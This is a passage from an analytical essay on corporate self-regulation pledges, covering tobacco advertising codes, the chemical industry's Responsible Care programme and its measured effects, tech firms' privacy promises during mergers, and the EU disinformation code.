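When studies linking smoking to cancer began to attract attention in the early 1950s, several companies advertised their brands as less harmful than others. The advertisements frightened smokers away from cigarettes in general. Sales per person fell by 2.8 percent in 1953 and 6.1 percent in 1954, and the trade press blamed the advertising for much of the decline. News of the research would have reduced sales anyway, but the advertising spread that news further.

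Calfee explains why companies ran advertisements that damaged their own industry. A company that frightens smokers gains all the customers who switch to its brand but bears only part of the loss from those who quit. Suppose a campaign shrinks a market of 100 units by 6 percent and raises the advertiser's share by two percentage points. A company with 6 percent of the market would go from 6 units to about 7.5, while a company with 35 percent would fall from 35 to 34.8. The two largest manufacturers, American Tobacco and Reynolds, which held 59 percent of the market in 1952, avoided such advertising, while the four smaller ones used it aggressively. One of the four, Brown & Williamson, was the only major company whose sales rose in 1954.

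The FTC ended this round of advertising with guidelines that barred health claims without scientific proof. It circulated them in 1954 and issued them formally the next year. The commission could not have enforced all the guidelines without long litigation, so it relied partly on the industry's wish to end the scare. Sales recovered in 1955.

A second contest began in 1957, after magazines published measurements showing that many filters removed little tar or nicotine. Manufacturers reformulated their cigarettes and advertised the new figures. The FTC tolerated this because laboratories could verify the figures. The average nicotine content of a cigarette fell from 3.01 milligrams in 1955 to 1.82 in 1959. Cigarette sales kept rising, but spending on advertising reached record levels.

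In late 1959 the FTC told the manufacturers that it would treat any claim of low tar or nicotine as a health claim. To make one, a company would have to prove that its cigarettes were safer, which would require years of research on people who had smoked them. In February 1960 the companies agreed to drop all such claims. Brown & Williamson reportedly resisted strongly. Along with Liggett & Myers, it had the most to lose, because both had just launched low-tar brands. American Tobacco and Reynolds had never advertised tar figures, so they had nothing to change. One advertiser complained, "You build a better mousetrap, and then they say you can't mention mice or ..." An industry spokesman said that the agreement would make the cigarette business a lot easier.

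The agreement held, and the 1964 code continued it. It was bad for smokers in one respect, because companies had less reason to reduce tar when they could not advertise the reduction. *Reader's Digest*, which had published many of the measurements, found practically no improvement in filter cigarettes between 1961 and 1963.

Calfee thinks the restrictions also softened the effect of the surgeon general's report. Sales per person fell by 3.5 percent in 1964 and rose again in 1965, although the evidence against smoking was far stronger than it had been in 1953. There are other possible explanations. Many of the most easily frightened smokers may already have quit, and others had switched to filters they believed were safer. Still, the comparison suggests that the part of the code companies followed most faithfully cost the industry as a whole little and may have earned it money.

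### Lorillard and American Tobacco leave

The restriction on tar claims lasted until the government changed its position. By 1966 the American Cancer Society and the Public Health Service were advising people who could not stop smoking to choose low-tar cigarettes, and the FTC announced that it would no longer treat tar and nicotine figures as deceptive. Meyner still held the FTC's earlier view that no adequate scientific evidence connected particular amounts of tar with health. Lorillard told him that it no longer considered itself bound by the code, but he quickly obtained promises from the other eight manufacturers to stay with it.

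Lorillard had strong commercial reasons to leave. Sales of Kent, its leading low-tar brand, had been falling under the restriction. A week after the announcement, TIME reported that the company was rushing out another low-tar cigarette, True, without test-marketing the packet. American Tobacco soon left too. It had avoided tar advertising in the 1950s, when its older brands dominated the market, but by 1966 it was falling further behind Reynolds and had two low-tar brands of its own to sell. Both companies may still have accepted some form of code. TIME described Lorillard as rejecting only the limits on tar and nicotine claims, and Lorillard took part in the industry's revised code in 1990.

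The cigarette code only partly fits the theory that pledges last when they end costly rivalry and fail when they limit sales. The companies stopped competing over tar for six years but went on pursuing young smokers, which fits the theory. But the tar agreement, which ended rivalry for everyone, also limited sales for companies with low-tar brands. Those companies stayed in while the FTC threatened to act against anyone who advertised tar figures, and Lorillard left as soon as the threat was gone. American Tobacco's change of course also shows that a company can benefit from a restriction when it joins and lose from it a few years later.

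The theory that firms keep pledges that end costly rivalry fits a later pledge even less well. In 1970, the major companies promised to print the FTC's tar and nicotine ratings in all their advertisements, while the commission was preparing a rule to require this. The promise revived the rivalry they had agreed to end ten years earlier. The FTC thought the promise had no legal force, and some companies occasionally used other figures, but the industry was still generally printing the ratings in 1985. Anyone who looked at an advertisement could see whether the rating was missing, and the FTC could have returned to its rule if companies had stopped printing the ratings. Easy detection and a credible threat of regulation therefore explain more of the record than the end of costly rivalry does, though a restriction is easier to maintain when it also saves firms money.

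### The offer to leave radio and television

The companies' largest offer of restraint concerned broadcast advertising. In 1967 the FCC required stations that carried cigarette commercials to broadcast antismoking messages as well, about one for every three commercials. Cigarette sales per person fell 6.8 percent over 1968 and 1969. In February 1969 the FCC said it would propose banning the commercials if Congress let a 1965 law on cigarette labelling expire that July.

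Warren Braren, a former manager in the broadcasters' code office, testified to a House committee that television networks and advertising agencies regularly overruled the office's staff, and that broadcasters had misled Congress into believing that self-regulation was making cigarette commercials less appealing to young people. The House nevertheless passed a bill that suited the tobacco companies. It strengthened the warning on packets, but barred federal agencies from regulating cigarette advertising for six more years and the states from doing so permanently. The bill met a backlash in the Senate.

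On 22 July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, spoke for all nine manufacturers before a Senate subcommittee. He said they would stop advertising on radio and television at the end of 1969 if the broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case. TIME's *Tobacco* called this a nearly unconditional surrender.

The companies could not safely carry out the offer on their own. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, including agreements to stop buying from someone. Broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials, could have sued the companies for collusion and claimed three times their losses. An informal assurance from the Justice Department, like the one the companies had sought for their code, would not have prevented a private lawsuit. Cullman therefore asked Congress for protection, which the National Association of Broadcasters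 was determined to fight. A single company could have stopped advertising without an agreement, but it would have left the audience to its rivals.

Congress solved the problem by banning the commercials in a law that President Nixon signed on 1 April 1970. The ban was due to begin on 1 January 1971. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation* records that legislators delayed it by one day so that broadcasters could sell time during the New Year's football games. Cigarette commercials stayed on the air about three months longer than they would have under Cullman's offer.

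The evidence that leaving television and radio was a truce to save money is stronger for the cigarette makers than for the distillers. Many in the industry believed that advertising moved smokers between brands but created few new smokers, so they could expect such a truce to be profitable. A ban would also end broadcasters' obligation to carry antismoking messages. According to Mother Jones, Cullman also expected the withdrawal to keep out new competitors, because launching a brand without television would be prohibitively expensive.

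Some of these hopes came true. Antismoking messages became much less frequent after the ban, and Americans smoked 554 billion cigarettes in 1972, 3 percent more than the year before. The number of adults aged 25 to 44, an age group that smoked heavily, was also growing, so the ban may have had little to do with the increase. Within a month of the ban, consumer magazines carried more than twice as many pages of cigarette advertising as a year earlier. Philip Morris, Reynolds and Liggett & Myers also sponsored motor races named after their brands, which kept the names on television.

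### Later and weaker law

The FTC had wanted warnings in cigarette advertisements from January 1965. In July of that year, Congress required them only on packets. The reference publisher EBSCO gives the wording Congress chose as "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." This was much milder than the FTC's drafts, which had mentioned death. The law also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements for four years, a ban Congress later extended to 1971. Warnings appeared in advertisements in 1972, seven years later than the FTC had wanted, under a settlement between the FTC and the six largest manufacturers.

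The code probably explains only part of this delay. Sherman describes it as a signal to Congress that the industry would regulate itself and that the FTC was getting in the way. But tobacco companies also had powerful allies in broadcasting and among legislators from tobacco-growing states, who might have weakened the rule even without the code. The code gave those allies a respectable reason to wait. In the model of forestalling law, citizens give up their campaign after firms have restrained themselves. Congress, by contrast, made its concession when the code had formally been in force for about seven months, too early to know whether companies would keep their promises about young people. It did not make the law's limits on the FTC depend on companies keeping those promises.

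The 1970 law banned the companies' commercials, but it too gave them something in return. The FTC had recommended a warning that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress chose a warning that named no disease and said only that the surgeon general had determined smoking to be dangerous. According to Mother Jones, industry lawyers also secured a clause limiting what states could do, and it became one of the companies' main defences when smokers sued them.

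Tobacco companies kept using voluntary codes against proposed laws in other countries. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* describes how Indian manufacturers, with help from multinational companies, promoted a code before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994 to ban tobacco advertising. In 2000, when Lebanese health officials were discussing a ban, a plan involving an executive of the advertising agency Leo Burnett called for the industry to choose some marketing practices it could give up voluntarily. The plan's aim, quoted in *The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*, was to "put the matter to bed" for "many years to come".

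## Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Chemical companies wrote their code after a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about twenty tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, in 1984. The leak killed at least 3,000 people and injured some 200,000, according to *Policing Pollution*, a study of the industry's response (Gunningham 1994). The public also blamed companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Dow's Canadian subsidiary had found a similar pattern a few years earlier, when it surveyed people living near and far from its factories. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged Dow by the industry as a whole.

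The code, called Responsible Care, began in Canada. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace it to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association issued in 1979. Signing was optional, and several members balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as a standard of care after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership. It then wrote six codes of practice with 152 elements, and a panel of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates reviewed successive drafts. The Canadian government was reviewing its law on toxic substances at the time, and the association hoped to forestall restrictive regulation.

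The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version in 1989 and required all of its roughly 180 members to take part. Together they produced most of the country's chemicals. Over the previous decade, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen by about half, to 14 percent.

### What members promised and who checked

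American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures and staff a company should have, but not what results it should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

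Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash's comparison of environmental codes across several American industries, reports that others learned little from these assessments. At first only a consultant hired to add up the totals knew how any particular member was doing, and there was no deadline for putting the codes into practice. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board. In 2000 it decided to rank members on some parts of the code and share the ranking with them but not with the public.

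From 1994, an American member could also ask for an outside review. A team of chemical industry managers and other people, including someone from the local community, visited the company and interviewed its staff. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for a transport accident, but did not evaluate whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000, about half the members had been through a review.

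The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. A board member described its approach in 1998 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, and an association depends on its members' dues. Canadian officials gave Moffet and colleagues another reason not to expel a company. It would keep making chemicals, and because the industry shares a reputation, its next accident would harm the other companies just as much, but they would have lost their influence over it. The Canadian association did ask one member to leave for neglecting the code's requirements on public outreach. It did not automatically remove members that broke the law. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation.

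The National Association of Chemical Distributors, an American group whose members store and deliver chemicals, started a code similar to Responsible Care in 1991 and enforced it much more strictly. It suspended several companies for missing the first deadline for self-assessments. It later expelled three that would not send their environmental policies to an outside verifier and nine that refused an on-site audit. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the distributors they used, so distributors faced a different inspection from each supplier and wanted one audit that all suppliers would accept. A distributor without such an audit risked losing business. Manufacturers faced no comparable demand from their customers until 1999, when Ford and General Motors told their direct suppliers to obtain certification under an international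 environmental standard.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure alone could make the manufacturers' code work. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register. King and Lenox combined these reports with employment records to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

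Adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading because some are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each one by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated, for every branch of the industry in every year, what a plant of a given size would be expected to release. A plant's score was

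relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

put on a standard scale so that they could compare plants in different branches. A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than others of its size and kind. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

Members were dirtier than non-members at the start, both because they had higher emissions than similar plants and because they tended to operate in more polluting branches of the industry. They were also larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals, as one would expect of firms with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised it or its brands.

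Members also improved more slowly after 1990. The table gives the main estimates, adjusted for size, starting emissions and other differences. The first two rows use the standard scale, on which companies' scores had a typical spread of 0.8. The last two use percentage points of total weighted emissions.

| Estimate | Companies | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members' yearly improvement minus non-members', 1990–1996 | −0.045 | −0.021 |
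| The same, comparing each firm or plant with itself | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Change in non-members' yearly improvement after 1990 | +10.8 points | +13.1 points |
| Change in members' yearly improvement after 1990 | +1.7 points | +5.7 points |

The yearly gap in the first row is small, and it loses statistical significance in the second, where King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms. Under that control, only companies that joined or left during the period can reveal an effect, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore warn against asserting strongly that the code made members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them better. The comparison of periods gives stronger evidence in the same direction, because the difference between members and non-members in the last two rows stayed significant under the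 same control. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but firms outside the code accounted for most of the acceleration after 1990.

King and Lenox conclude that opportunism overcame peer pressure. Without inspections or penalties, companies could take the credit for membership and leave the effort to others. This explanation fits the figures, but they contain no direct evidence of motive, and the models explain only a few percent of the variation in how fast firms improved. King and Lenox also suggest a more innocent explanation. If members reported their releases more carefully than other firms, they would have looked dirtier in 1990 than they were, and might have had fewer cheap improvements left to make. Non-members may also have improved faster because activists and regulators focused on companies without the code's protection.

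The finding that members were dirtier than non-members does not clearly show adverse selection, because most members in 1990 had not chosen to join Responsible Care. They already belonged to a trade association, founded in 1872, when it made the code compulsory. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence because they knew what they were signing. They were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, though by less than the original members were. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid being associated with dirtier ones.

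Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade association programmes and found that those without explicit sanctions may attract the more polluting firms, while a credible threat of expulsion can prevent this. The chemical distributors' experience suggests that this is because a company that means to ignore a code gains little by joining an association that will send in auditors.

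### A second look at the same plants

King and Lenox could not fully separate the effect of the code from the kind of company that joined it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to do so by looking for factors that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. Suppose Dow has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Dow has then already done some of what Responsible Care requires, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. If membership reduces pollution, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than a similar plant whose owner had no such reason to join.

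This method cannot work for firms with a single plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used a firm's past membership in the trade association, including whether it had belonged before the code existed. This instrument is weaker because old members may differ from other firms in ways that affect their pollution today.

The final version of their analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to statistically equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equaled about four years of progress. An earlier draft, with fewer plants and a different measure, had put the average effect between a 2 percent reduction and a 12 percent increase. This difference is a reason not to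 rely on the exact figure. Neither version found the reduction that members had promised, and in the draft the code significantly lowered pollution at only about 1 percent of members' plants.

The draft has one result suggesting that peer pressure worked. Membership did less harm at plants that had polluted more to begin with, and some of the dirtiest may have improved. The association's staff and leading companies concentrated on laggards, so any effect of their pressure should have appeared at these plants.

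### Staying in without performing

The chemical trade associations never renounced Responsible Care, although some companies left the associations because of it. The distillers, by contrast, voted to end their advertising ban, and Lorillard told the administrator of the cigarette code that it no longer considered itself bound. A chemical company could keep its membership, sign its self-assessment every year and change very little. This silent non-performance differs from open withdrawal mainly in how outsiders can respond. Customers and legislators who know that a firm has withdrawn can decide what to do about it, but if the firm says nothing, they are left relying on a promise that may no longer affect anyone's conduct.

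A firm that breaks its promise silently also keeps the benefits of having made it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one American chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Moffet and colleagues report that the Canadian association increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members, and lobbied against parts of a law that would have strengthened the government's powers over toxic substances. A company that resigned would have given up its share of these advantages, so as long as nobody checked, a company that did not want to pay to follow the code was better off staying in and doing little.

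More checking can lead companies that don't comply with a pledge to quit the program instead. Nash notes that some American companies reportedly resigned when their trade association began pressing them to improve.

It is also difficult to say which members broke their word. The pollution code asked for ongoing reductions but didn't specify how large, so a company whose emissions fell slowly had arguably complied. The emissions studies show that members as a group did not deliver the better performance that the code was supposed to demonstrate to the public, but because the studies compare groups, they cannot identify a company that signed in bad faith. Researchers could learn even this much only because a federal law had forced every large plant to publish its releases. King and Lenox think their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries.

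### What the code may have achieved

Defenders of Responsible Care can fairly object that a register of routine releases captures only part of what the programme covered. Bhopal was an accident, and several of the six codes dealt with preventing accidents or preparing for them. Researchers who interviewed 16 medium-sized American members in 1995 found that some had merely written down their existing practices, while at others senior managers had put significant resources into the code. But virtually all had become more involved with their neighbours, and all 16 had begun auditing the companies that transported their chemicals. A few had dropped distributors that fell short.

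Canadian members' emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. The association began publishing members' emissions and waste figures in 1991 and made reporting compulsory for members in 1993. Moffet and colleagues caution that federal reporting rules, a government programme on toxic substances and legal limits on some chemicals also contributed to the cuts. People they interviewed inside and outside the industry thought that Responsible Care had helped spread the cuts beyond a few leading firms. There is no comparison with non-members to test this, and the association represented nearly all of the country's chemical manufacturing.

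The strongest evidence for the defenders comes from the same two economists who found that members polluted more. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents at 2,963 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted only accidents that firms had to report to the federal safety regulator, which were those that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

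That estimate depends heavily on the method. In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The finding of a large benefit rests on an estimate that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the code, nearly four times the rate at other plants. To make that estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic releases that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share had to cut pollution anyway, so joining cost them less, and the economists argue that this share does not directly affect accidents. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

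They also tried matching, which pairs each member's plant with a non-member's plant that looked about equally likely to belong, judging by size, industry and other recorded characteristics. The difference in accidents between the two groups gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the other estimate. Matching can miss unrecorded differences. If members ran more dangerous processes than their paired plants, for instance, it would understate the benefit. The true effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods estimated that the code reduced accidents, and even the smaller reduction would have saved an estimated $180 million a year.

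A code could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain that safety often improves when senior managers pay attention to it, and Responsible Care made chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting toxic releases usually requires new equipment, and many of the releases were legal, so a company could spend a lot and get little back. Members seem to have kept the part of the pledge that paid for itself, which is little evidence that they would keep a promise that cost them money.

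### Compulsory certification

After some resistance, the American association responded to the criticism. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later account by Andrew King from the Tuck School of Business, describes new leadership for the programme, outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping members that failed to comply. Independent certification became mandatory in 2005. King saw signs of progress, including evidence that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced the toxic waste they generated. But he and his colleagues published that evidence in 2005, so it cannot measure the effect of mandatory certification.

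Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether the certification requirement reduced accidents. They followed 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in accidents after 2005 at members' plants with the change at non-members' plants. This comparison separates the effect of certification from any general fall in accidents, such as one caused by better technology. They found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents, including when they accounted for the fact that firms choose whether to join.

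This result is disappointing for anyone who expects an outside audit to fix a weak code, but it has limits. Serious accidents are so rare that a study can easily miss a moderate improvement. The earlier American data included only 304 in almost 24,000 plant-years. Members may also have made the easier safety gains before 2005. Finally, Li and colleagues looked only at accidents, whereas the clearest failure before certification had been on pollution.

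A compulsory audit can also fail to test what matters. The voluntary reviews of the 1990s established that a company had procedures, but a plant can have excellent written procedures and not follow them. A group of manufacturers had recognised this problem in their distributors and paid for a separate inspection that described how workers actually unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks. The manufacturers needed more than a document about unloading to decide whom to do business with.

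### Inspectors and threats

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with self-regulation in American nuclear power, where a government regulator could impose penalties. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical firms, and regulation shielded them from much of the competition that makes safety spending costly. The regulator alone therefore cannot explain the institute's success.

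Short and Toffel (2010) offer evidence from a much larger set of plants in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency encourages such commitments by reducing penalties for firms that report themselves. Facilities that made the commitment were more likely to improve their compliance when regulators heavily inspected both them and their competitors. They were less likely to improve if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

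Inspection helped, but threats did not. Short and Toffel argue that an explicit threat can undermine managers' own sense that they ought to comply. A simpler explanation is that threats draw promises from reluctant firms, which then do the minimum, while facilities that volunteer without a threat already intended to improve. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with the data. Under either one, a promise made to escape an immediate penalty deserves less trust than the same promise made freely, and regulators need to keep inspecting after receiving it.

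Government inspectors at these facilities were also enforcing laws that applied whether or not a facility had made a pledge. Many of the promises Responsible Care's members made went beyond the law, so an inspector who found a member's toxic releases unchanged would often have had no violation to report.

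## Online platforms: privacy promises and the EU disinformation code

Technology companies have often made their promises while a government was deciding whether to let them buy another firm, and these promises were narrower than the ones chemical companies made to the public at large. Google promised to keep certain browsing records anonymous when it bought DoubleClick, an advertising network, and WhatsApp reassured its users when Facebook bought it. Google kept its promise for about nine years and WhatsApp for about two.

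### Google and DoubleClick's records

DoubleClick placed advertisements on other companies' websites and recorded which sites each browser visited. In 1999 it bought a data broker that held people's names, addresses and interests. Privacy advocates objected that DoubleClick could now attach names to its browsing records, and after an FTC investigation it sold the broker at a loss. In 2000, online advertisers formed an association that promised to tell people when members collected their data and to let them opt out.

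When Google agreed to buy DoubleClick in 2007, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that privacy would be the company's "number one priority" in designing new kinds of advertising. In its privacy policy, Google promised to target DoubleClick's advertisements using only information that did not identify people. The FTC cleared the purchase that December, saying it had no authority to impose privacy conditions unrelated to competition, so the promise was still voluntary when Google completed the deal.

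Google kept the promise for nearly a decade, according to ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*. When it began pooling data from its other services in 2012, it still left out DoubleClick's records, although DoubleClick's tracking technology came to be used on half of the million most popular websites. In the summer of 2016, Google removed the promise from its privacy policy. Under the new text, browsing habits "may be" combined with information from Gmail and other Google services.

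Outsiders can miss a breach that a firm discloses if the firm presents it as something else. Google asked existing users to opt in, and a spokeswoman stressed that anyone who declined would notice no change. For new accounts, Google switched the combination on by default. The request to existing users had titles such as "Some new features for your Google account", and press coverage that summer described the change as giving people more control over advertisements. It was October before ProPublica explained what Google had deleted.

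Google's rivals had moved to named tracking first. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would track its users by name on any website that carried its "Like" button, and data brokers were matching their mailing lists with online shoppers, so advertisers could buy elsewhere what Google had promised not to offer. Google gave a different reason, the "smartphone revolution". An advertising network treats someone who uses a phone and a laptop as two people unless it can recognise the same account on both. Both explanations can be true, because smartphones made named data more valuable to every company that sold advertising.

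### What Facebook told the European Commission

In February 2014 Facebook announced that it would buy WhatsApp, a messaging service, for about $19 billion. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum told users that nothing would change for them. That August, Facebook asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve the purchase, and told it that Facebook could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal in October. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

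The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017 for twice giving incorrect or misleading information about its WhatsApp takeover, once in its application and once in answer to a question. *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) explains that automatically matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts was already possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew it. The fine was not for breaking a promise to users. If Facebook had said truthfully in 2014 that it could match the accounts but did not intend to, it could have changed its mind in 2016 without committing this offence. The Commission added that its decision was unrelated to any privacy or consumer protection issues that WhatsApp's new terms might raise.

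The fine was less than 1 percent of what Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, and the approval stood. The Commission had also examined the purchase assuming that Facebook could match the accounts, and had still found no harm to competition.

A government has great power over a company that needs its approval for a merger, but it loses most of that power once it approves. Regulators can keep some of it by making a promise a formal condition of approval. Neither Google's promise about browsing records nor Koum's assurance became a condition, so both companies could later change their terms without putting their mergers at risk.

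### When competitors disappear

Google rewrote its promise while Facebook was competing hard for its advertisers. Dina Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, argues in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook's privacy terms got worse for the opposite reason, because it had run out of rivals. She treats the loss of privacy as a monopoly rent, the extra profit a firm can collect because customers have nowhere else to go. A monopolist usually collects it by raising prices, but Facebook charged its users nothing, so it took more of their data instead.

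Facebook had many competitors in its early years and presented itself as the private alternative. In 2007 it introduced Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. After users protested, Facebook let them turn Beacon off and later closed it. In 2014 the company began using people's browsing across the web to choose which advertisements to show them, and this time it kept the practice. In On the Media's *The Cost of Facebook's Monopoly is User Privacy* (2020), Srinivasan said that Facebook "flipped that switch" in June 2014, the month Google left social media.

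Under the repeated-game condition, dominance can either weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to keep a promise. A firm loses little when customers catch it breaking a promise if they have nowhere else to go, but it also earns less by keeping a promise when it has strong rivals.

Srinivasan's argument has met both legal and factual objections. The lawyer Kristen Limarzi rejected the legal claim in a reply, *Facebook Is Not An Illegal Monopoly* (2020). American law does not forbid a monopolist to charge a high price, in money or in data, unless it gained or kept its position by improper means, so worse privacy terms alone would not win a case. When Germany's competition authority used reasoning similar to Srinivasan's, Facebook argued that the regulator was wrong to link privacy law with antitrust, according to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*. The EU's highest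 court disagreed in 2023, ruling that a competition authority may take breaches of data protection law into account. *Antitrust Law As A Tool Against Privacy Abuses* (Reiss and Geyer, 2022) observes that American courts have also begun to recognise loss of privacy as a competitive harm.

In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not hold a monopoly in social networking, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The ruling concerned the market at that time, while Srinivasan's argument depends on the market of 2014, before TikTok existed.

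The factual objections are harder to answer. Google kept Google+ open to the public until 2019, so June 2014 is a debatable date for its exit. A company also does not plan a change of that size within a month. Beacon was far more conspicuous than targeted advertising, so users might have forced Facebook to withdraw it even in 2014. Google moved in the same direction two years later, despite having Facebook as a powerful rival, which suggests that browsing data linked to users' names had become too valuable for either company to leave unused.

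Google and Facebook competed fiercely for advertisers, who preferred the company with more detailed data, but hardly competed for users who wanted privacy. Someone who disliked DoubleClick's tracking had no practical way to switch to another company. Too much competition for advertisers and too little for users could both have weakened the same privacy promise. Facebook's history alone cannot prove that the loss of rivals caused it to weaken its promise, but it makes it unsafe to assume that a company will find its promises easier to keep once it has beaten its competitors.

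### The EU disinformation code

The EU's disinformation code allows a better comparison because several large companies made the same promises and then faced the same change in the rules. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The Commission reviewed the code two years later and found that companies applied it unevenly and that it lacked common definitions.

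A stronger version of the code followed in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Each company chose the ones relevant to each of its services. The measures included some on political advertising, access to data for researchers, and cooperation with fact-checkers. Companies agreed to publish regular reports with specified figures.

The EU was also preparing the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. According to its preamble, the 2022 code should eventually become a code of conduct under that law. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that joining would remain voluntary, but independent auditors would check every year whether the largest platforms had kept the commitments they had chosen. A platform with a poor result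 would have a month to deal with the auditors' recommendations. Refusing to join without a valid explanation could count against a platform when the Commission decided whether it had broken the law.

Twitter was the first to leave the code, in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it and three months before the DSA's main duties began to apply to it. Its first report under the 2022 code had been short of data and had given no information about its commitments to fact-checkers. The company, renamed X, was still subject to the DSA after leaving the code, and the Commission opened a formal investigation of it in December 2023. Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. But when the other companies had to decide in January 2025 which commitments to carry into the new system, X had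 been out of the code for twenty months and had not yet been fined.

### What each company dropped

The Commission published the companies' revised lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that has signed the code, counted 31 percent fewer measures than before. The table adds up the nonprofit's figures for each company's services, so a measure that Meta accepted for both Facebook and Instagram counts twice.

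| Company | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change | Measures on fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 223 | 101 | −55% | Dropped all |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | Kept 8 of 11, on a condition |
| Google | 216 | 155 | −28% | Dropped all |
| Meta | 292 | 253 | −13% | Kept most, under review |

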